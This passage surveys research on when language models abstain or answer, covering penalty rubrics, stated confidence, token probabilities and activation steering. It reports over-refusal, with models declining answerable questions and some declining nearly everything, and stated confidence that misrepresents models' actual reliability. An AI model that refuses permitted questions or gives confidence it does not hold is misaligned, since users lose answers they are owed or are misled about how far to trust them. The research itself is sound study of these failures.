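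### Questions with something missing

Prompts do much better when the reason to abstain is visible in the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some are matters of taste, and some leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The datasets also include answerable questions, to identify models that abstain too readily.

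The main measure is recall. A second language model judges the replies, counting caveats and partial answers as abstentions along with a plain "I don't know". Its judgments matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. Recall varied from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

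Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a system prompt describing the situations in which a model shouldn't answer. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstentions. The prompt gives a model more information than permission to say "I don't know" does. A model can use the description to check a question for a missing weight or a false premise, but it can't use any such description to find out whether it has learned Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers still doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

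*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports results for a similar two-sentence prompt, which asks the model to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, correctly abstained on 47.0% of unanswerable questions without the prompt and 74.8% with it, when it wrongly declined 0.6% of answerable ones. For the larger Qwen3-8B, correct abstentions rose from 47.8% to 78.7%, and it declined no answerable questions with the prompt. Treating the 4B model's two rates with the prompt like prudence and over-conservativeness gives a d′ of about 3, compared with 0.7 for the permission prompt on TriviaQA. The estimate of 3 is imprecise because it depends on very few false abstentions, but the difference is very large.

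The prompt probably works so well here because the model has often already detected the problem, and permission to abstain lets it act on that. Li and Gu found that without the prompt, Qwen3-4B invented a missing premise in more than two out of five of the cases where it had pointed out in its reasoning that the premise was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

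Training models to reason seems to make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. When one of the two, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy improved but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. However, the comparison covered only two pairs of models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

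One category in AbstentionBench comes closer to testing ordinary ignorance. It consists of questions whose answers have changed since the model's training data ended. The wording of such a question may not show that the model's answer is out of date. On the dataset that tests this, models that answered more questions correctly tended to be worse at abstaining.

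## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

Telling a model to answer only if it is confident leaves open how much confidence is enough, and models differ widely on this. A prompt can instead state how many points a wrong answer loses, as some school exams do, which fixes the level of confidence below which answering isn't worthwhile.

### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

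p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when this is above 0, which means

p > L / (1 + L) = t

The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
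| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. A blind guess at a birthday has a one-in-365 chance of being right, so if a right answer earns one point, a penalty of just 0.003 points for a wrong one means that guessing loses points on average.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. They call a question an open rubric if it specifies how errors and abstentions will be scored.

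A rubric can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, the model should again answer only when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the same scores as for L = 3.

Kalai and colleagues used this reward version in their experiment. In text added to each question, they gave the credit for abstaining and told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, so the model didn't have to work out the threshold itself.

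### How four frontier models responded

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all the SimpleQA questions. They asked each question without a rubric and then with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

The table compares scores with and without the rubric. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the rubric scores for penalties of 3 and 9. The scores without a rubric at those penalties are estimates based on the published scores at 0 and 1. This works because a penalty can't change the model's replies if the prompt doesn't mention it.

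| Model | L = 1, no rubric | L = 1, rubric | L = 3, no rubric | L = 3, rubric | L = 9, no rubric | L = 9, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

The rubric raised every score, some by a lot. Without it, GPT-5 answered about 44% of all questions wrongly. With a 90% threshold, GPT-5 answered between 15% and 20% wrongly, assuming it got no more questions right than when told to guess.

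But the models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. On the same assumption, each of the four was right on at most about 74% of the questions it answered at the 90% threshold. At L = 1, the rubric raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, less than a third of the way to the roughly 0.50 it would have scored by declining exactly the questions it was going to miss.

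A rubric can also make a model abstain less. Without a rubric, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. When instructed never to abstain, it declined 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was correct, so its usual abstentions were fairly well chosen.

Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a case study. They ran the models at default settings, without adjusting for cost, and they concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. They mainly wanted to test whether open rubrics reward developers for adopting a consistency check that reduces errors. The comparison with no rubric also mixes two changes, since the rubric both mentions abstaining and sets a threshold.

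### Mentioning abstention and setting a threshold

Moon varied the two separately. The main experiment used 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), with three versions per family, saved at successive stages of training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the rubric was the one Kalai and colleagues had used.

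In half of the prompts, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

| | No rubric | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

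Abstention could hardly rise from 93% with the line, but without the line it could have risen much more, and it fell. Four of the other open models Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Rewording the rubric mattered more than changing its threshold. All the prompts below set the threshold at 75%, except the last, which sets none.

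| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rubric | 20% |
| The same rule as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Paraphrase that suggests "I don't know" and lists the points for each outcome | 35% |
| Paraphrase that says to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Original rubric plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Plain instruction to say "I don't know" if the model doesn't know | 55% |

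The two paraphrases mean the same thing, but their results differ by 25 points. The plain instruction, which gives no threshold, produced more abstention than any version of the rule that lacked the "I abstain" line.

Moon also followed individual questions to check whether models apply the threshold consistently, which abstention rates can't show. If a model declines a question when the threshold is 50%, it should decline it at 90% too, because its chance of being right hasn't changed. Moon checked five thresholds from 50% to 99%. Without the added line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and OLMo 3's final version did so on 40.1%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might have changed the model's estimate of its chance of being right, but in either case the rubric would not be a reliable control.

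With the "I abstain" line, the decisions were much more consistent, mainly because the models declined to answer nearly every question. They could have been following the rule if they were less than 50% confident in almost every answer. For OLMo 3's final version, that would mean less than 50% confidence on 483 of the 500 questions. But when Moon asked it directly, it stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers.

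### What a model needs to follow a threshold

According to Moon, a model can benefit from a stated threshold only if abstention is an available reply, the model compares the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it. The "I abstain" line helps only with the first requirement, and making abstention available can by itself produce a very high abstention rate.

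Moon tested the comparison separately by giving the model the probability. The prompt contained the model's own answer to a question, a stated chance that the answer was correct, and the rubric. The model then had to choose whether to answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 80%, for example, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

Moon's measure is 1 for a model that switches perfectly between the two thresholds and 0 for one that behaves the same at both. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The measure penalizes models that respond gradually, but other figures also show a weak response. When the threshold was 50%, OLMo 3's final version became more likely than not to answer at a stated chance of 55%. When the threshold was 90%, it did so at 68%. Its effective cut-off moved by 13 points when it should have moved by 40.

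Some models may not have accepted the chance stated in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave it about as much weight as their own assessment of the answer, so a weak response from them doesn't prove that they failed to compare the two numbers. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated chance, so its result is better evidence of such a failure.

The models did better when the prompt contained no actual question. In this abstract version, the average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 models scored between 0.30 and 0.51. The models could apply the rule to some extent, but mostly didn't when the prompt included a real question and answer.

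Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had found the same contrast in larger commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and stated the points for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. One scoring rule gave 0 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model could never gain by answering and should always have refused, whether or not it knew the answer. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

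Wu and colleagues then turned the choice into a pure gamble, in which the models could pick one of four boxes or refuse to play. With the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently reason about the bet but failed to apply that reasoning when answering questions. This failure is separate from an inability to judge which answers are likely to be right, so improving that judgment wouldn't necessarily fix it.

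### Splitting the decision into steps

If models can do each part of the task, doing the parts one at a time might help. Wu and colleagues identified three parts: answering the question, estimating confidence in the answer and working out whether the bet is worthwhile. They tried separating these with a single prompt that listed the steps in order, and with a chain of three prompts, each of which received the result of the one before.

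The table shows average scores for six models when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which makes the threshold about 89%. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams, and MMLU covers 57 subjects.

| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of points or refusing | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Points stated, steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
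| Points stated, separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the points helped only a little, and listing the steps in one prompt was no better overall. Splitting the steps into separate prompts helped much more and made the models far more likely to write out the expected score before deciding. In one example without that calculation, a model was 95% confident but declined because a loss of 8 points seemed too large. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered.

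Always refusing would have scored 0, so most of these averages are still poor. An improvement from −3.66 to −1.31 could come from refusing more questions at random, since that moves any negative score towards 0. But random refusals can't raise a positive score. On MedQA, GPT-4o went from 0.15 to 0.48 with separate prompts, so it must have refused a larger share of the questions it would have got wrong than of those it would have got right.

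The method can lower scores when the penalty for a wrong answer is small. With 4 points for a correct answer and 1 lost for a wrong one, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should always answer. The models still refused some questions, and separate prompts lowered the average GPQA score slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering a refusal option in such cases.

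Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, also did best with separate prompts. At the 89% threshold on GPQA, OpenAI's o3-mini scored −1.69 with no mention of points, −1.74 with the points stated and −0.52 with separate prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68, −1.41 and −0.23 in the same three conditions. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may combine the steps better.

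*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. It asked each model for an answer and its confidence, and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Abstention barely changed as the penalty rose. Confidence didn't change either, which is correct because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

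The mismatch was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many disciplines. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is over 90% confident. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% but still answered most of the questions, getting roughly 70% of all questions wrong. Discarding answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold would have removed nearly all of this loss.

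Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference, although Moon's "I abstain" line had a huge effect. This may be partly because the prompt still asked for "your best answer", whereas Moon's line allowed only an answer or an abstention. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this is only a guess. A wording that works on one model may not work on another.

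### Do larger models follow the rule better?

Larger models seem to respond more to a stated threshold. On a revised version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four finished small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study generally did. Moon also found that, in three model families, the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. For Qwen3, the measure of this response rose from 0.15 at 8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 14 billion.

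That skill carried over poorly to real decisions. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt and Qwen3-14B judging its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' flat results seem to conflict with the rising abstention in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Many of Wang and colleagues' models were also smaller, cheaper versions. Either difference could explain the gap, and neither study separates their effects.

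Models that respond more to the stated threshold can still adjust by the wrong amount. The frontier models answered too many questions at high thresholds, and some models decline too many at low ones. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. Such models adjust in the right direction but over too narrow a range, so when a user asks for a 90% threshold, the model answers as if the threshold were much lower.

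One exception to the poor scores is the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which scored 0.33 at a threshold of 75%, well above the 0 for always abstaining. But its abstention rate stayed between 36% and 40% whatever the threshold, so its good score came from choosing well which questions to decline, not from adjusting to the threshold.

Moon's study tests only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, on short factual questions. It varies the threshold in only one basic wording, with and without the extra line. The study can't show that the largest models ignore thresholds, and the frontier results suggest that they don't.

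### Combining payoffs, confidence and principles

The best evidence for a prompt-only remedy comes from Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*. In their prompt, they ask the model for a confidence score with each answer, tell it the payoffs, and list five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining only when p is above 70%.

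After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess. This gave them the share of errors that the model had withheld and the share of correct answers that it had kept, which correspond closely to prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Here are the results for three models on PopQA, with d′ calculated from the published shares as before:

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept | d′ |
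|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain permission | 29.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Plain permission | 70.4% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain permission | 0.2% | 100% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 1.3 |

When Llama-3-8B was allowed to say "I don't know", it declined almost every question, and I-CALM made it usable. With I-CALM, Gemini withheld more of its wrong answers and gave more of its correct ones at almost the same abstention rate, so it became more selective. GPT-5 mini mostly answered more often, with little change in d′.

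Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method that ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps as many as I-CALM does. They measured selective abstention as the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. They report that I-CALM improves this measure by 28.7% on average, with gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the average gain therefore comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

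Zong and colleagues built the prompt up in stages and tested it in 15 combinations of models and question sets. The full version scored highest on this measure in 14 of them.

Each part of the prompt seems to do something different. When the researchers removed the request for confidence, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions. When they removed the payoffs, it answered 76% and got more of them wrong. The five principles made it more cautious, so it withheld 63.6% of its errors instead of 48.1%, but kept only 80.8% of its correct answers instead of 90.0%. Its d′ was 1.2 with and without the principles, so for this model they probably shifted the cut-off without improving selectivity. They may do more for Gemini and Llama, whose largest gains came when the researchers added them.

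The payoffs influence the model, but not in the way the arithmetic requires. Zong and colleagues tested some extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. They apparently left out the principles, since the first row matches their results for the version without them.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 1.2 |
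| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 1.3 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 1.3 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 1.2 |

Multiplying the penalty for an error by 100 had practically no effect, in line with what Wang and colleagues found. A large reward for abstaining had an effect, but far too small. When abstaining earns 40 points and the best possible answer earns 1, GPT-5 mini should never answer, yet it still gave over two thirds of its correct answers. The payoffs changed how often it abstained, but d′, which measures its ability to pick the right questions to abstain on, barely changed in any of the four cases.

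Moon's results are hard to reconcile with the importance of the abstention reward, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rubric is itself a reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention at all matters more than the size of the reward. That would fit the results for moderate rewards, but the jump to 40 points clearly changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour.

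I-CALM also hardly changes how many questions a model could answer correctly if forced to, and Zong and colleagues tested it only on short questions with a single correct answer. Even with I-CALM, GPT-5 mini got 35.5% of the PopQA questions it chose to answer wrong, Gemini 32.2% and Llama 51.5%. Under the payoffs stated in the prompt, they averaged about 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21 points per question, respectively, while each would have scored 0.4 by never answering.

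## Stated confidence compared with the model's internal signals

A user who gets "I don't know" learns only that the model's uncertainty passed some cut-off, whereas a stated confidence lets the user choose the cut-off. Someone settling an argument in a pub might accept an answer at 60% confidence, while someone checking a drug dose might want 99%. But this only works if the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

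### Ways of asking for confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. Percentages are easy to compare with accuracy or a threshold, but models often give high percentages for nearly every answer, as OLMo 3 did in Moon's test.

A researcher can also give the model a list of phrases to choose from, each standing for a range of probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

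Another method is to ask for several guesses with a probability for each. For Adam Kalai's birthday, a model might list 15 June, 3 July and 1 January. The probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so a model that gives substantial probability to its second and third guesses can't put 95% on the first. However, the model may still give those other guesses almost no probability.

Finally, the model can answer first and judge the answer in a second turn. Kumaran and colleagues combined this with their ten phrases, showing each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer. The model then doesn't have to answer and judge at once, but the second turn won't help if the model has learned something false and still treats it as true.

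### How often models expressed doubt in 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. They asked the models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 49 different prompts, and collected about 125,000 replies.

Only 5% of the answers to an ordinary prompt expressed any confidence or doubt. The share was 16% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and 65% with a prompt to express certainty.

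When the models stated how confident they were, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Across all the prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained one such as "I'm not sure". The answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time.

The phrases still carried some information, because 68% of the answers that expressed doubt were wrong. If we treat the two kinds of phrase as a two-level confidence scale, these figures imply an AUROC of roughly 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

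Answers without any such phrase can mislead too. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that leaves out its doubts therefore has much the same effect on readers as one that claims to be sure. (Human raters' dislike of hedging seems to be one reason why models leave them out.)

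### Stated confidence and token probabilities in 2026

Kumaran and colleagues compared the confidence that models state with a signal that users don't normally see. Before a language model writes each token (a small piece of text), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single digit, the probability of the chosen digit is a measure of the model's confidence.

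The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on them. The models answered without reasoning first. Their raw token probabilities were too high, so the researchers rescaled them using another 1,000 questions. They also replaced each phrase the models used to state their confidence with a probability based on how often answers with that phrase had been correct.

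| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence | Same, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Rescaling nearly eliminated the calibration error but did not change the AUROC, because assigning "Almost certain" a lower probability can't separate the right answers labeled with that phrase from the wrong ones.

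Token probabilities were more informative than stated confidence in all four models, most of all in GPT-4o. The two correlated only loosely, at 0.32 to 0.43, so the models had a usable signal that their stated confidence mostly did not reflect.

It is somewhat unclear how good this signal is. Kumaran and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90 for the token probabilities on the questions they used for rescaling. The lower figures in the table come from the questions they used to test abstention, so those figures better indicate how useful the signal could have been to the models in that test.

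### Other signals of doubt

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. A model that is sure of a date may still split its probability between "15 June" and "June 15th", in which case a low probability for either reflects uncertainty about the wording rather than the date.

P(True) avoids this problem. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". This resembles asking for a percentage in a second turn, except that the number comes from the token probabilities rather than the model's text.

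Another signal is agreement between repeated samples. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, for instance, suggest that it was guessing. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. It groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Three identical dates give an entropy of 0, and three different ones give ln 3, or about 1.1. The method requires several answers to every question, which makes it more expensive. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

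In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used these signals to decide which answers to reject, and chose the cut-offs using separate questions. They tested LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions about pictures, and Qwen3.5-2B on maths problems from AbstentionBench. Some of the questions had no valid answer. Each score below is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

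| Signal used to reject answers | Picture questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 71.1 |
| Stated confidence | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 36.5 | 73.8 |
| Highest token probability | 36.5 | 76.1 |
| P(True) | 37.3 | 75.4 |

Stated confidence was again the weakest signal, and on the maths problems it was no better than rejecting nothing. None of the signals helped much with the picture questions. Both models are small, and the unanswerable questions had a flaw visible in the question or the picture, so we can learn little from these results about gaps in a model's factual knowledge.

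Researchers can look for signs of doubt in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the coming answer will be right. If a probe could do this well, the activations would contain information about the model's errors that the model doesn't express in its words or token probabilities.

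Kumaran and colleagues' best probe for correctness in Gemma, which read the activations just before the answer, had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 for token probabilities. Activations at the same point were much better at predicting whether Gemma would abstain when it later had the option, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence. Gemma's internal state seems to contain more information about whether it will abstain than about whether its answer is right.

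This was a simple probe on one model, and a more powerful probe might find more. Signals can also work better on other kinds of question, for which Yona and colleagues collected AUROCs of up to 0.85.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

Kumaran and colleagues designed a four-phase experiment to find out whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, which gave the researchers a token probability for each answer. In the second, they saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, the researchers falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

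The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low in the first phase. For GPT-4o, a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily Wikipedia text about it could be found. But even with all these predictors combined, the fit was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstention remains unexplained.

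The models also needed very different levels of confidence to answer under the same prompt. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, DeepSeek at 74%, Qwen at about 68% and Gemma at 38%. The analysis excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on just 4% of the questions. The results therefore apply to models that already abstain some of the time.

The third phase tested causation by changing Gemma's activations (activation steering). The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "confidence direction". They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed new questions.

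Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something along this direction controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the ordinary sense. Gemma abstained whenever the fifth option had the highest probability, and the researchers built the direction partly from that same probability, so the direction may partly represent the tendency to abstain. For the same reason, their estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect is partly true by construction.

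Steering also did very little to make Gemma's abstentions more selective. Per 100 questions, Gemma gave about 20 right and 14 wrong answers when steered towards low confidence, compared with about 50 right and 43 wrong when steered towards high confidence. The extra abstentions avoided about 29 errors but lost about 30 correct answers. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have avoided 27 or 28 errors.

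### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to estimate privately the probability that their answer was correct and to give it only if that probability was above a threshold. Otherwise they were to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100%.

All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but Gemma did so only with a reworded prompt. With the original wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about 34% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The two versions mean practically the same thing, so the wording seems to have determined whether the model used the rule at all, as in Moon's experiments.

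If a model had 80% confidence in an answer and followed the rule exactly, it would give that answer until the threshold passed 80%. On curves fitted to each model's choices, DeepSeek became more likely to abstain than to answer at a threshold of about 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. All four were therefore too cautious at this level of confidence, and GPT-4o was the most cautious. The switch from answering to abstaining was also gradual. For GPT-4o, raising the threshold from about 15% to about 77% increased the probability of abstaining only from 27% to 73%.

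The fitted curve helps to explain why GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. At that threshold, GPT-4o needed about 60% confidence before it was more likely to answer than to abstain. It may have abstained more readily than it would have said "I don't know" because abstaining came with an offer of free advice from an all-knowing model.

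GPT-4o's extra caution at higher thresholds wasn't very selective either. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of the answers the model gave by only about 1.1 percentage points.

### Changing activations to make models abstain

If prompts don't reliably change a model's behavior, a developer could change its activations directly instead. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

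*Dr. No* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Hasanov and colleagues looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and features that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model read the question, they strengthened three of the abstention features and weakened three of the answering features. They made larger adjustments if the abstention features were already active, to avoid making the model decline everything.

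| | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture questions** | | | |
| No intervention | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |
| **Maths problems** | | | |
| No intervention | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.1 |
| Abstention prompt | 67.5% | 82.4% | 74.2 |
| Steering | 69.2% | 88.2% | 77.6 |

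Steering's large gain over prompting on the picture questions is misleading, because the prompt made LLaVA decline almost every question. Steering was only 3.5 points better than no intervention and 1.4 points better than rejecting answers by P(True). The gain on maths is smaller but more convincing, because steering beat the prompt on both answerable and unanswerable problems. Changing only the cut-off for declining couldn't improve both.

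Steering did worse on some other tests. The MM-UPD benchmark pairs each answerable picture question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. In Hasanov and colleagues' results, steering beat prompting on only one of the benchmark's three parts, although they write that it did so on all three. Steering scored 57.6% and the prompt 52.3% when the question didn't fit the picture. The prompt led 50.5% to 45.5% when the answer options didn't fit the question, and 37.7% to 30.2% when the correct option was missing.

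The comparison may also favour steering, because the researchers tuned its strength and location on separate questions for each benchmark but seem to have used a fixed prompt. A prompt tuned in the same way might not have made LLaVA decline nearly every question.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction that would make a model abstain on any kind of question. They used questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations on answerable questions from those on unanswerable ones, then extracted what the three differences had in common. They did this separately for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

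Adding the shared direction raised abstention from 0% to between 88% and 93% on TriviaQA questions that the models had previously attempted. Adding a random direction of the same strength raised it to at most 13%. Subtracting the shared direction made the models answer most of the unanswerable questions they had previously declined.

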